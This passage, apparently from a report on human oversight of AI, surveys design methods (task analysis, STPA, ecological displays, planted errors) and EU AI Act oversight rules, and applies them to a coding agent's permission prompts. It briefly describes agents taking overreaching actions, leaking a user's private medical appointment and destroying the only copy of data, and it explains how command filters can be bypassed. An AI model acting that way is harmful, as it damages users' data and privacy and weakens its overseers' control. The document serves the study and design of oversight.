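Cognitive task analysis is a group of methods for finding out how skilled people think while they work. In one common version, the critical decision method, an interviewer asks an expert to describe a difficult case she has handled. Together they draw up a timeline and mark each point where she had to make a judgement. The interviewer then asks what she noticed there, what she expected to happen next and what a beginner would have missed. The designer uses the answers to decide what a display must show or a course must teach. To improve permission prompts, an interviewer could ask programmers about times they almost let an agent delete something important, and what made them stop.

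These interviews uncover knowledge that experts have not written down. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter reported in 1993 that experienced nurses recognised infections in premature babies partly from signs that the medical literature did not mention. A 2013 meta-analysis by Tofel-Grehl and Feldon found that training based on cognitive task analysis beat other training by about 0.87 standard deviations. The evidence is good for teaching but weaker for displays. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, mention a ship's bridge whose designers used task analysis and received safety and design awards and high ratings from users, but neither the awards nor the ratings show that crews made fewer mistakes.

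Interviews about past cases also say little about situations that nobody has met yet. Cognitive work analysis, which Jens Rasmussen and the engineer Kim Vicente developed, starts instead from what limits the work, whoever does it. In Vicente's 1999 version, the designer works out in turn:

1. what the workplace is for, and which functions and equipment serve that purpose
2. what has to be done in recurring situations
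3. which strategies could do it
4. how people and machines could share it
5. what skills people would then need

An analyst using this method for a software company would record that customers' data must survive, that this depends on backups, and that some folders have none. She could do this before the company had bought any AI agents. Neelam Naikar and colleagues used the method to judge competing designs and plan the crew for an Australian early-warning aircraft that did not yet exist. Their work shows that analysts can use the method without existing users to interview. It doesn't show that the method led to a better aircraft, because nobody built a second one by another method for comparison.

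### Displaying the limits

Ecological interface design, which Vicente and Rasmussen proposed in 1992, turns the first step of that analysis into a display. The designer lists the relationships that must hold if the system is working, finds a way to measure them, and draws them so that a violation is visible at a glance. In a water tank, for example, the level should rise by the difference between inflow and outflow. An ecological display shows both flows and the level they imply, along with the usual pump and valve settings, so an operator can see that water is disappearing even if no engineer anticipated the leak.

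Catherine Burns and colleagues tested ecological displays in 2008 with licensed operators in a full nuclear plant simulator. When the operators had no procedure to follow, ecological displays improved situation awareness compared with both traditional displays and other modern ones, mainly while the operators were still detecting the problem. In scenarios with a procedure, the displays had no clear benefit. The improvement without a procedure is encouraging for oversight, since an overseer is most useful in cases that nobody planned for.

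This approach is harder to apply to AI agents because their choices don't follow physical laws as water in a tank does, and no equation can determine whether an agent has understood a request. Some limits on an agent are still as definite as the level of a tank, such as whether a file has another copy or whether a message would leave the company. A designer could display these, but the experiments so far have involved industrial plants and vehicles, so the benefit for people overseeing AI is a guess.

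### Shifting work with workload

In adaptive automation, the machine takes over more work when the person is overloaded and gives some back when they have too little to do. The designer has to choose what triggers a transfer (an event, a drop in performance or a physiological signal), which task to transfer, and how the person learns of it.

In 2009, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser tested an adaptive aid with people supervising several simulated drones and ground vehicles. One group identified targets by hand, another always had an automatic aid for this task, and a third had the aid only once a person began to miss changes on a map. Both kinds of aid helped, but the adaptive one improved detection of changes and lowered workload more than the permanent one did. Temporarily returning a task to people can also help. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people who took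 back an automated monitoring task for ten minutes were afterwards better at noticing automation failures.

A coding agent could use both ideas, for instance by holding back non-urgent prompts while the programmer is typing and occasionally leaving her a task to do by hand. But neither experiment involved an AI agent. Measures of workload also give conflicting results, so an agent that relied on one of them could easily interrupt at the wrong moment.

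### Accidents as failures of control

Older hazard analyses mostly look for parts that might break. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats an accident as a failure to control the system. Such a failure can happen even when every part works as its designer intended. According to the *STPA Handbook*, the method covers human operators as well as software. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) notes that STPA does not deal with reliability or the likelihood of risks.

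The analysis has four steps. Uber's test car in Tempe is a useful illustration, although hindsight makes the steps look easier than they are:

1. The analyst names the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them. A pedestrian's death is a loss, and a car driving towards someone without slowing is a hazard.
2. She draws the control structure. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, teach people to look for the controller, the process it controls, its control actions and the feedback it receives. In the car, both the software and the operator controlled the brakes.
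3. For each control action, she asks whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to take it, to take it at the wrong time, or to stop it too early or too late. Braking a second late is dangerous.
4. She works out why a controller might do this, and writes requirements to prevent it. Uber's software delayed braking because engineers feared false alarms, and the operator got no alert that would have made her look up.

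*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) points out that each requirement can be traced to a hazard and a loss. This makes it harder for a manager to drop a safeguard without noticing what it was for.

In one of the few controlled tests, 21 students applied STPA and two older methods to systems such as a train door controller (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*). STPA was the most effective at identifying safety requirements for software but took these beginners longer. The experiment counted the requirements identified and did not measure whether the methods reduced accidents. Google has adopted STPA for its online services, as its engineers describe in an article for the computing association USENIX. One of them, Theo Klein (2025), says in *Mapping a Better Future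 with STPA* that the method has prevented major incidents. The summary of his talk gives no figures, and prevented incidents are hard to count.

Researchers have started to apply STPA to AI. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to an AI tool that itself performs STPA, treats the engineer on call as one of the controllers, and derives 29 principles for the tool. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to agents that act for a user. In the paper's example, an agent moves a work meeting because it clashes with the user's appointment at a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases, and its email to colleagues gives the reason.

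Doshi and colleagues start from what each affected person values, such as privacy, and use it to identify losses to prevent, then requirements, then rules that software outside the agent can enforce. Under these rules, some actions are always blocked, some must always happen, some may go ahead without asking, and some need the user's confirmation. Users therefore see a prompt only when a decision could cause a real loss. In a formal model with the rules in place, a software search found none of the leaks of private data it looked for, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. But Doshi and colleagues did not test the rules on a working agent or the prompts on users. They also restrict the method to agents with a narrow task, because nobody can write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything.

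### Guidelines for AI products

Guidelines offer advice for many products at once, whereas STPA starts from a particular system. The best-known set is the 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction that Saleema Amershi and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, published in 2019. They collected more than 150 recommendations from two decades of research and industry practice and merged them into a list of 20. Members of the team then looked for examples of each in existing products and cut the list to 18. Next, 49 design practitioners looked for cases where 20 popular AI products followed or violated the guidelines, and said which guidelines were unclear. Finally, experts compared the old and new wording of the guidelines the team had revised.

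This process tested whether designers could understand the guidelines and find uses for them, but not whether products that follow them are safer. A later study by Tianyi Li and colleagues also measured opinion, by asking people what they thought of imaginary products that either followed or broke a guideline.

The guidelines cover how a product should behave at first use, during use, when it is wrong and over time. Several suit AI agents well, such as making clear what the system can do and how often it makes mistakes. But they were tested on products such as music recommenders, navigation apps and email filters, whose mistakes usually do little harm. Making correction easy doesn't help when an agent deletes something that cannot be recovered. The guidelines also don't address which actions an agent may take without permission, or how a person's attention changes between the first permission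 request and the sixtieth.

Faas and colleagues offer twelve considerations specifically for overseers, drawn from their grading workshops and from research on what makes work satisfying. Workshop participants wanted a clear role, insight into the AI's abilities, a meaningful contribution and contact with other overseers. Participants only designed interfaces on paper, so the workshops show what they wanted but did not test whether the designs would help them catch errors. The tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed for three months also had needs, such as a shared standard, that no interface could meet alone.

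### A framework for the whole arrangement

Gaube and colleagues therefore describe the organisation around the interface as well. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law requires it. "Deliberate" means that someone has assigned and trained these people, so a colleague who happens to notice a mistake does not count as an overseer.

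The framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. In the hospital example, the task layer contains the AI tool, the radiologist who uses it to look for bleeding, and the rules under which they work. The oversight layer contains a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, a safety officer who watches for declining accuracy, and their software. One person may have a role in both layers, such as a radiologist who overrules the tool and also reports a pattern of errors.

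Oversight takes three forms. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or stops a single output before it does harm. In systemic oversight, people use results from many cases to retrain the system or change the work around it. In compliance oversight, someone enforces laws and contracts, for example by using patients' reports to demand that a hospital retrain its model. The last two overlap, since both can lead to retraining, but they seem to differ mostly in the reason for acting and the authority behind it.

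The three standards of success, handover, error detection and synergy, call for different evidence. For handover, where a person takes over when the AI fails, an evaluator should measure how quickly and how well people take control. To test error detection, the evaluator needs known errors and must also count false alarms. For synergy, the evaluator has to measure the person and the AI separately as well as together. An employer who hasn't said which standard applies can describe almost any result as a success.

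Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they noticed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other, so the template can reveal gaps, at least to the researchers who wrote it. They tested whether the template was feasible to use but did not test whether it reduces harm. They also acknowledge that real-time oversight may be impossible for some multi-agent systems.

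### An inventory of measures

Within such an arrangement, an employer still has to choose specific measures. Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen for AI agents, in six groups:

- Friction makes people think before they approve, for example by having them record their own view first (a form of cognitive forcing).
- Decision design determines which actions reach a person, and whether one at a time or in batches.
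- Monitoring of overseers looks for signs of fading attention, such as shorter reviews with an unchanged approval rate.
- Training includes regular practice without AI.
- Scheduling covers breaks, rotation and shifts.
- Role design gives the job to someone who is competent and does not gain from approving.

They argue for combining measures, and note that breaks, rotation and planted errors work even when an overseer doesn't realise that she is tired. They do not test the combination. Much of the list comes from other fields, and the evidence for individual measures varies a lot:

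| Measure | Main origin | Evidence from people overseeing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Experiments with AI advice | Tested, with mixed results |
| Approving each consequential action | AI agents | Tested. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, and Yan's participants blocked 59.6% of overreaching actions |
| Setting limits for the agent beforehand | AI agents | Tested once. People mostly chose "ask" and then approved |
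| Checklists and summaries of the agent's work | AI agents | Tested on groups of 12, with no clear gain in accuracy |
| Tracking how often people override | Medicine (drug alerts) | Recorded in logs, but not validated as a sign of attention |
| Planting errors | Airport screening | Used to measure people, not yet to keep them alert |
| Practice without AI | Process plants and aviation | No direct test |
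| Breaks, rotation and shifts | Vigilance experiments and aviation rest rules | No direct test |
| Rewards for careful checking | Experiments with AI advice | Tested together with feedback. People rejected more wrong answers |
| Overseers who do not gain from approval | Argument about incentives | No direct test |
| Tracking whether people seek more evidence when stakes rise | New proposal | Untested |
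| Tracking whether the agent's style changes as people tire | New proposal | Untested |

A measure borrowed from another field may still be worth using. Tiredness is much the same in a cockpit and an office, so rest breaks probably transfer well. Override rates transfer less well, because even in medicine they are not very informative until someone checks whether the overrides were right.

### Planting errors

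Planted errors can provide cases where the right answer is known, which logs and approval rates lack. Airports have used them for years under the name threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun, a knife or a bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message that the threat was artificial if she reported it, or that she missed it if she didn't. Mitchell and colleagues propose doing the same with an agent's output, and giving an overseer who misses planted errors a break, other work or more training. They would test agents in a similar way, for instance by asking one to summarise a deleted file and checking whether it reports that it can't.

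Planting errors may improve detection as well as measure it. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of searching with frequent targets and feedback. The bursts seem to have lowered people's threshold for reporting a target, so some of the gain probably came with more false alarms.

Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much time the reviewer would lose to needless refusals if her employer planted dangerous commands among her prompts. When one action in 1,000 is dangerous and a miss is seventy times as bad as a false alarm, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 catches 37% of dangerous actions and stops 1% of harmless ones. If her employer plants one dangerous command among every 60 prompts, and she cares as much about catching it as a real one, dangerous commands become about 18 times as common. With the best criterion for that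 rate, she catches 87% of them, both planted and real, but also stops 19% of the harmless ones. At 60 prompts a day and two minutes for each needless refusal, she loses about 22 minutes a day.

An employer who plants errors continually can use the detection rate to estimate how often reviewers catch real errors that look similar, which an occasional test does not allow. But if reviewers learn to recognise planted errors by their style, the rate is a poor estimate of how often they catch real ones.

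Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the ethical objection that this is workplace surveillance. An employer could collect the data to protect customers and later use it to decide whom to dismiss. They also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people are judged by it. A programmer whose bonus depends on catching planted errors might reject anything unusual, or warn her colleagues when she spots one.

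The objection is strongest against scores for individuals, which are also the least reliable. With one planted command a day, a programmer sees about 20 in a month. If she catches ten, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between 30% and 70%. A team of 50 would see about 1,000 in the same month, so a measured rate of 50% would be accurate to within about three percentage points. Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger reached a similar conclusion about airports in 2005. They recommended pooling data until the sample is large enough, using a large and representative library of threats, and allowing for how hard each image is.

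An employer could show each programmer her own results, keep only team totals, and use those totals to judge the prompts rather than the people. This would answer much of the objection, but the company would still be deceiving its staff in small ways and should get their agreement first. It would also have to give up the automatic breaks that Mitchell and colleagues suggest. They call a missed planted error direct evidence of degraded judgement, which is doubtful because a reviewer who catches 37% of dangerous commands at her best will miss most of them even when alert. To detect fatigue, an employer would have to compare tired and fresh people on the same errors.

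### Redesigning the permission prompts

The programmer who gets sixty prompts a day can serve as a test case for these methods. Suppose her employer wants only a few of those prompts to reach her, and wants her to be able to judge the ones that do.

The designer begins with STPA. The loss is a customer's data, and the hazard is that the agent destroys the only copy. In the control structure, the programmer controls the agent and the agent controls the files, but her only feedback about the files is the agent's description of them. Approving a deletion is dangerous when no backup exists. She might do so because the description is wrong, because the previous fifty-nine prompts were harmless, or because she is in a hurry. More training would address only the second and third causes, and probably not very well.

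Johnsen and Park recommend the hierarchy of controls, a ranking from safety engineering. Removing a hazard comes first, followed by replacing it with something safer, alarms and displays, procedures and training, and finally personal protective equipment. Here, the employer can remove most of the hazard by having the computer move "deleted" files to a holding area for 30 days, which makes the sixtieth prompt unnecessary. If the agent is wrong about the folder, the customer's program may stop working for a while, but someone can put the files back.

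The designer sorts the remaining actions much as Doshi and colleagues do. The daily numbers are invented:

| Treatment | Examples | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead | Reading project files, running tests, edits that can be undone | 50 |
| Goes ahead with a compulsory safeguard | Deletions, which move files to the holding area | 7 |
| Blocked | Switching off backups, changing these rules | 1 |
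| Needs approval | Emptying the holding area early, changing a live database, sending customer data outside the company | 2 |

The computer's file system and network have to enforce these rules, because a filter that only reads the agent's commands would miss a harmless-looking Python script that deletes files when it runs. This approach also partly overcomes the limitation to narrow agents, since the designer has to foresee only the few ways a coding agent can do permanent damage, not everything it might try.

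For the two remaining prompts, cognitive task analysis would show what experienced programmers check and, following ecological interface design, the prompts could display the relevant limit. If the agent wants to empty the holding area because the disk is full, the prompt could state that one folder has no other copy, that the customer database tried to open it 40 minutes ago, and that the deletion would be permanent. These facts should come from the file system and the backup records, not from the agent. Beside "allow" and "deny", a third button would keep the files and ask a colleague. If she doesn't answer, nothing should happen. Johnsen and Park report that people in a crisis can need ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly, so a ten-second chance to object would be of little use.

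In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the programmer provides real-time oversight. For systemic oversight, a colleague with no stake in her deadline could review a random sample each week of the actions that went ahead without approval, and change the rules if necessary. For compliance, a security officer could check that these reviews take place.

The same calculation as before suggests how much this could help. Suppose the rules refer 33 of every 1,000 actions to her, including nine-tenths of the dangerous ones. About one in 37 of the actions she reviews is then dangerous, instead of one in 1,000. With a d′ of 2 and her best criterion, she would catch 91% of the dangerous actions that reach her, or 82% of all dangerous actions, and refuse about eight harmless ones. When she reviewed everything, she caught 37% and refused ten harmless ones. Her sensitivity may be lower, though, because the harmless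 actions that reach her will look more alarming than average. With a d′ of 1, she would still catch 79% of all dangerous actions but refuse about 18 harmless ones. The calculation assumes that she uses her best criterion, but she may not, since even Anthropic's fresh testers approved most dangerous commands.

### Measuring whether it worked

Fewer prompts and happier programmers would not show that the redesign made anyone safer, because switching the prompts off would achieve both. Nor would a lower approval rate, which should fall anyway once routine commands no longer reach her. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, similarly caution that a button for taking over does not prove that a person has effective control. The employer should measure:

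- the share of planted dangerous commands that the rules stop, that people stop, and that get past both
- the share of harmless commands that people refuse, without which the first figure is hard to interpret
- the time that people spend on each decision and lose to needless refusals
- how many people switch the prompts off or find a way around them
- how often someone restores files from the holding area, and how long it takes to notice that they are missing

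The planted commands should change only the text on the screen, as in Anthropic's experiment, so that a mistaken approval does no damage. Some should look entirely ordinary, because people and rules may do well on obvious cases and fail on the rest. Commands that test the rules need to run on a separate machine with copied data.

It would be better to assign programmers at random to the old or the new prompts than to compare last month with this month, since the agent or the projects may have changed in between. If people stop 14% of planted commands with the old prompts, about 100 programmers in each group, with one planted command each, would be enough to detect a rise to 30%. Smaller companies could plant several commands per person over a few months, or pool their results with others.

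The employer should decide beforehand what counts as failure. If people stop more planted commands but also refuse far more harmless ones, the new prompts have made them more suspicious without making them better at telling the two apart, and the designer should reconsider what the prompts display. If the rules account for nearly all the commands stopped, the company may not need the last two prompts, or may need a different person to answer them. The measurements should continue after the first month, when the prompts are no longer new, and restart with each new version of the agent.

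## Human oversight in law and standards

The European Union's 2024 AI Act probably wouldn't require the programmer's employer to take any of these measurements. Its rules on human oversight apply only to high-risk AI systems, and a coding agent is not normally one. High-risk systems include tools for recruitment, credit scoring, education and border control (Annex III), and AI in products such as medical devices and lifts (Annex I).

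Suppose the employer also buys an AI tool that ranks job applicants, and a recruiter decides whom to interview. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidance looks at how much such a tool actually influences decisions. The tool can therefore be high-risk even though the recruiter formally decides. Under the Act, the company that developed the tool is its provider and the employer is its deployer.

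### What Article 14 requires

Under *Article 14* (European Commission, text as amended up to 27 July 2026), providers must design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Overseers are therefore supposed to catch errors that testing and risk management missed, which are likely to be the hardest to see.

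The safeguards must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which it is used. A provider can build them in, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the hiring tool, the provider might add a button that reverses a rejection and tell employers to review a random sample of rejected applicants. Article 14 requires "effective" oversight but sets no minimum rate of error detection.

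It also lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| What overseers must be able to do | What research suggests |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | People can learn the limits of a stable system, but they watch poorly for rare faults, and an update can make their experience out of date |
| Remain aware of automation bias | People can learn what it is, but no known method reliably prevents it |
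| Interpret the output correctly | Explanations help mainly when people can check them easily |
| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | People can do this if their employer lets them, but they often override the wrong cases |
| Stop the system in a safe state | This works if stopping is safe and people notice the problem in time, which Uber's operator in Tempe did not |

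The abilities to override and stop the system correspond to what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and the abilities to understand the system and interpret its output correspond to epistemic access. Awareness of automation bias is the closest match for self-control. Article 14 does not address the overseer's intentions. A recruiter whose bonus depends on filling vacancies quickly could have all five abilities but little reason to use them. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

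### Awareness of automation bias

The duty concerning automation bias could require the recruiter only to know that people tend to over-rely on AI, or also to notice when she is doing so herself. A paragraph in the instructions is enough for the first, but researchers do not know how to ensure the second. Parasuraman and Manzey found no training or instructions that reliably prevent the bias, and the pilots who shut down a healthy engine did not recognise it in themselves.

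The law is presumably meant to improve the recruiter's decisions, but a warning that makes her suspicious of every recommendation would only shift her criterion, so that she rejects more recommendations without getting better at telling good ones from bad.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for making providers responsible for users' awareness of automation bias, because the bias also depends on design and context. It also finds the awareness requirement hard to enforce. If an employer gives a recruiter an hour to review 200 applications, she has 18 seconds for each. The provider can warn her about automation bias, but only the employer can give her more time. An inspector cannot observe her awareness, but could test how often she follows planted wrong recommendations and how often she rejects correct ones. Such a test would make the duty enforceable, but the duty would then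 concern her performance rather than her awareness.

### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule if they consider it disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

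If each verifier wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4%. But face recognition software tends to select people who look alike, and a close resemblance may fool both verifiers. Requiring separate verification is sensible because it stops one person from simply agreeing with the other.

Competence also matters more than experience with the software. In 2015, David White and colleagues tested people on lists of possible matches from a system that screens passport applications. Students made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the system daily did no better. Specially trained facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points. An employer that appoints two experienced users could therefore provide the number of people the rule requires but get much less protection than it expects.

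### The deployer's duties

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include giving the recruiter more time, but the article does not specify how much is enough.

A weaker duty applies to every provider and deployer, including the programmer's employer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, requires them to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual. Before the amendment, the Act required them to ensure a sufficient level.

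### When the duties apply

The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26. They now apply to the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in the products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028. The amendment gives two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and member states were slow to set up national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (November 2026) gives the same dates and notes that they are fixed, so they will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

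Some systems will stay exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. The exemption for existing models could discourage providers from improving oversight, because a provider that thoroughly redesigned a poor interface might lose it.

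The amendment also moves AI in machinery, which could include warehouse robots, to separate rules that must reflect the Act's high-risk requirements by August 2028. For other products, the Commission can limit requirements such as Article 14 where existing product law protects people at least as well.

### Green's objection

In 2022, Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some emphasised officials' discretion, and others called for "meaningful" human input, for example by requiring that officials be able to override the algorithm. Green argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight described in these policies.

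His second argument was that these policies make flawed systems look acceptable. When critics say an algorithm is unreliable, an agency can reply that an official will check its output. If the official misses an error, she may become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame in place of the agency and the vendor.

Green wanted institutions to carry the burden instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The agency would then have to make this justification available for public review and get democratic approval before going ahead.

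The evidence supports Green's first argument for many common arrangements, but not all. People and an AI together classified birds more accurately than either did alone, and Yan's participants blocked most overreaching actions when they decided on each one. Whether people can oversee a system depends on the task, the system and how their accuracy compares with the system's. This variation strengthens the case for Green's proposal, since an agency cannot assume that oversight will work just because it worked elsewhere.

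Green's second argument has less direct support. Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, says in a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. This supports the mechanism Green describes, but it does not show how many agencies adopted a bad system because a policy promised oversight.

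### Can institutions test oversight?

The strongest reply to Green is that his evidence mostly concerns badly designed oversight, so it doesn't show that people are incapable of overseeing well. Laux argued in 2023 that institutions should design oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. His principles include requiring overseers to justify their decisions, limiting how long they serve and having several people decide together. Gaube and colleagues, who include Laux, likewise think effectiveness depends on designing people's roles, the technology and the organisation together.

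In the podcast, Laux imagines a company that gives an overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then ticks a box to record that it has instructed her. He says the company would have to test what she does with the instructions to find out whether they work. He would like researchers to evaluate every such policy before anyone relies on it, but accepts that this is slow and expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the same range of options, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works.

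Green and Laux both want evidence that a particular form of oversight works. They disagree mainly over what should happen when that evidence is missing. Under Green's proposal, the agency may not use the algorithm. Under the AI Act, the provider of a hiring tool can assess its own compliance and sell the tool, and Article 14 doesn't expressly require an experiment with recruiters. Green's rule seems right where a mistake could cost someone their liberty or income. Democratic approval would be much harder to arrange for the thousands of private companies that buy software, but they could still be required to publish test results.

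A test does not need many participants. If 29 recruiters each receive one planted error of a certain kind and all of them catch it, the provider can be 95% confident that similar recruiters would catch at least 90% of such errors under the same conditions. If one recruiter misses the error, the provider needs 46 recruiters in total to support the same claim. Choosing realistic errors and keeping the recruiters from guessing that they are in a test is harder. A regulator must also be willing to let a system fail the test.

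Courts could create pressure for evidence after harm has occurred. In Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the complaint is that current laws require someone to be present without ensuring that they can do the job. He starts from a formula that American courts use, under which a company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the loss L:

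B < P × L

In a hypothetical example, a coding agent has a 2% chance each year of destroying the only copy of a customer's data, at a loss of $500,000. The expected loss is $10,000 a year. A holding area for deleted files that costs $1,000 and prevents nearly all of that loss is clearly worthwhile. A reviewer who costs $20,000 and catches 37% of dangerous deletions prevents an expected loss of only $3,700. A company that hired the reviewer instead of adding the holding area would have chosen the wrong precaution, even though it could show that it had a human in the loop.

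Htin argues that the burden of precaution, B, is effectively infinite when a clinician must verify patterns that only the AI can detect. That is true of checking each output directly, but a hospital may have less burdensome precautions, such as a second scan. He would also protect companies that follow a recognised standard, so the content of those standards is important.

### The state of the standards

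A provider that follows a European standard written for the AI Act will be presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). If the standard on oversight is a checklist, a provider could gain this presumption of conformity without testing whether anyone catches an error.

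The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on a draft, prEN 18229-1, that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is also writing a standard on human oversight. Laux called it "not near completion" in the podcast, when the EU was still planning to postpone its high-risk rules.

Vatn and Myklebust (2026), in *Human factors in the age of AI*, call the lack of human factors standards for modern AI a significant gap. They note that the next edition of IEC 61508, a major standard for safety-related control systems, refers more clearly to AI and cybersecurity but still contains little about people. In the meantime, they suggest using the American standard ANSI/HFES 400 to rate how ready a system is for its users. Following it would at least make a company examine human performance throughout development, though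 it was not written for AI oversight.

### How aviation and nuclear regulators do it

Regulators in older industries ask for more direct evidence. American and European rules for large aircraft require the manufacturer to show that trained crews can safely do their tasks with the cockpit equipment. Depending on the design, the evidence may include trials with pilots in a simulator or in flight. For a new nuclear control room, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review guidance calls for crews to work through realistic scenarios in a simulator, judged against criteria set in advance. Operators must also pass written and practical examinations to get a licence.

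The value of such a regime depends on its scenarios. Testing the hiring tool with only obvious errors would repeat Boeing's mistake of leaving the faulty sensor out of its simulator tests.

The nuclear approach also suits a small number of plants with licensed crews better than software that thousands of companies use. A plant's control room may stay much the same for years, while a provider may update an AI model several times a year. Regulators would have to decide which updates require a new test with people. They could start by requiring one after each substantial modification, when the AI Act already requires a new conformity assessment.
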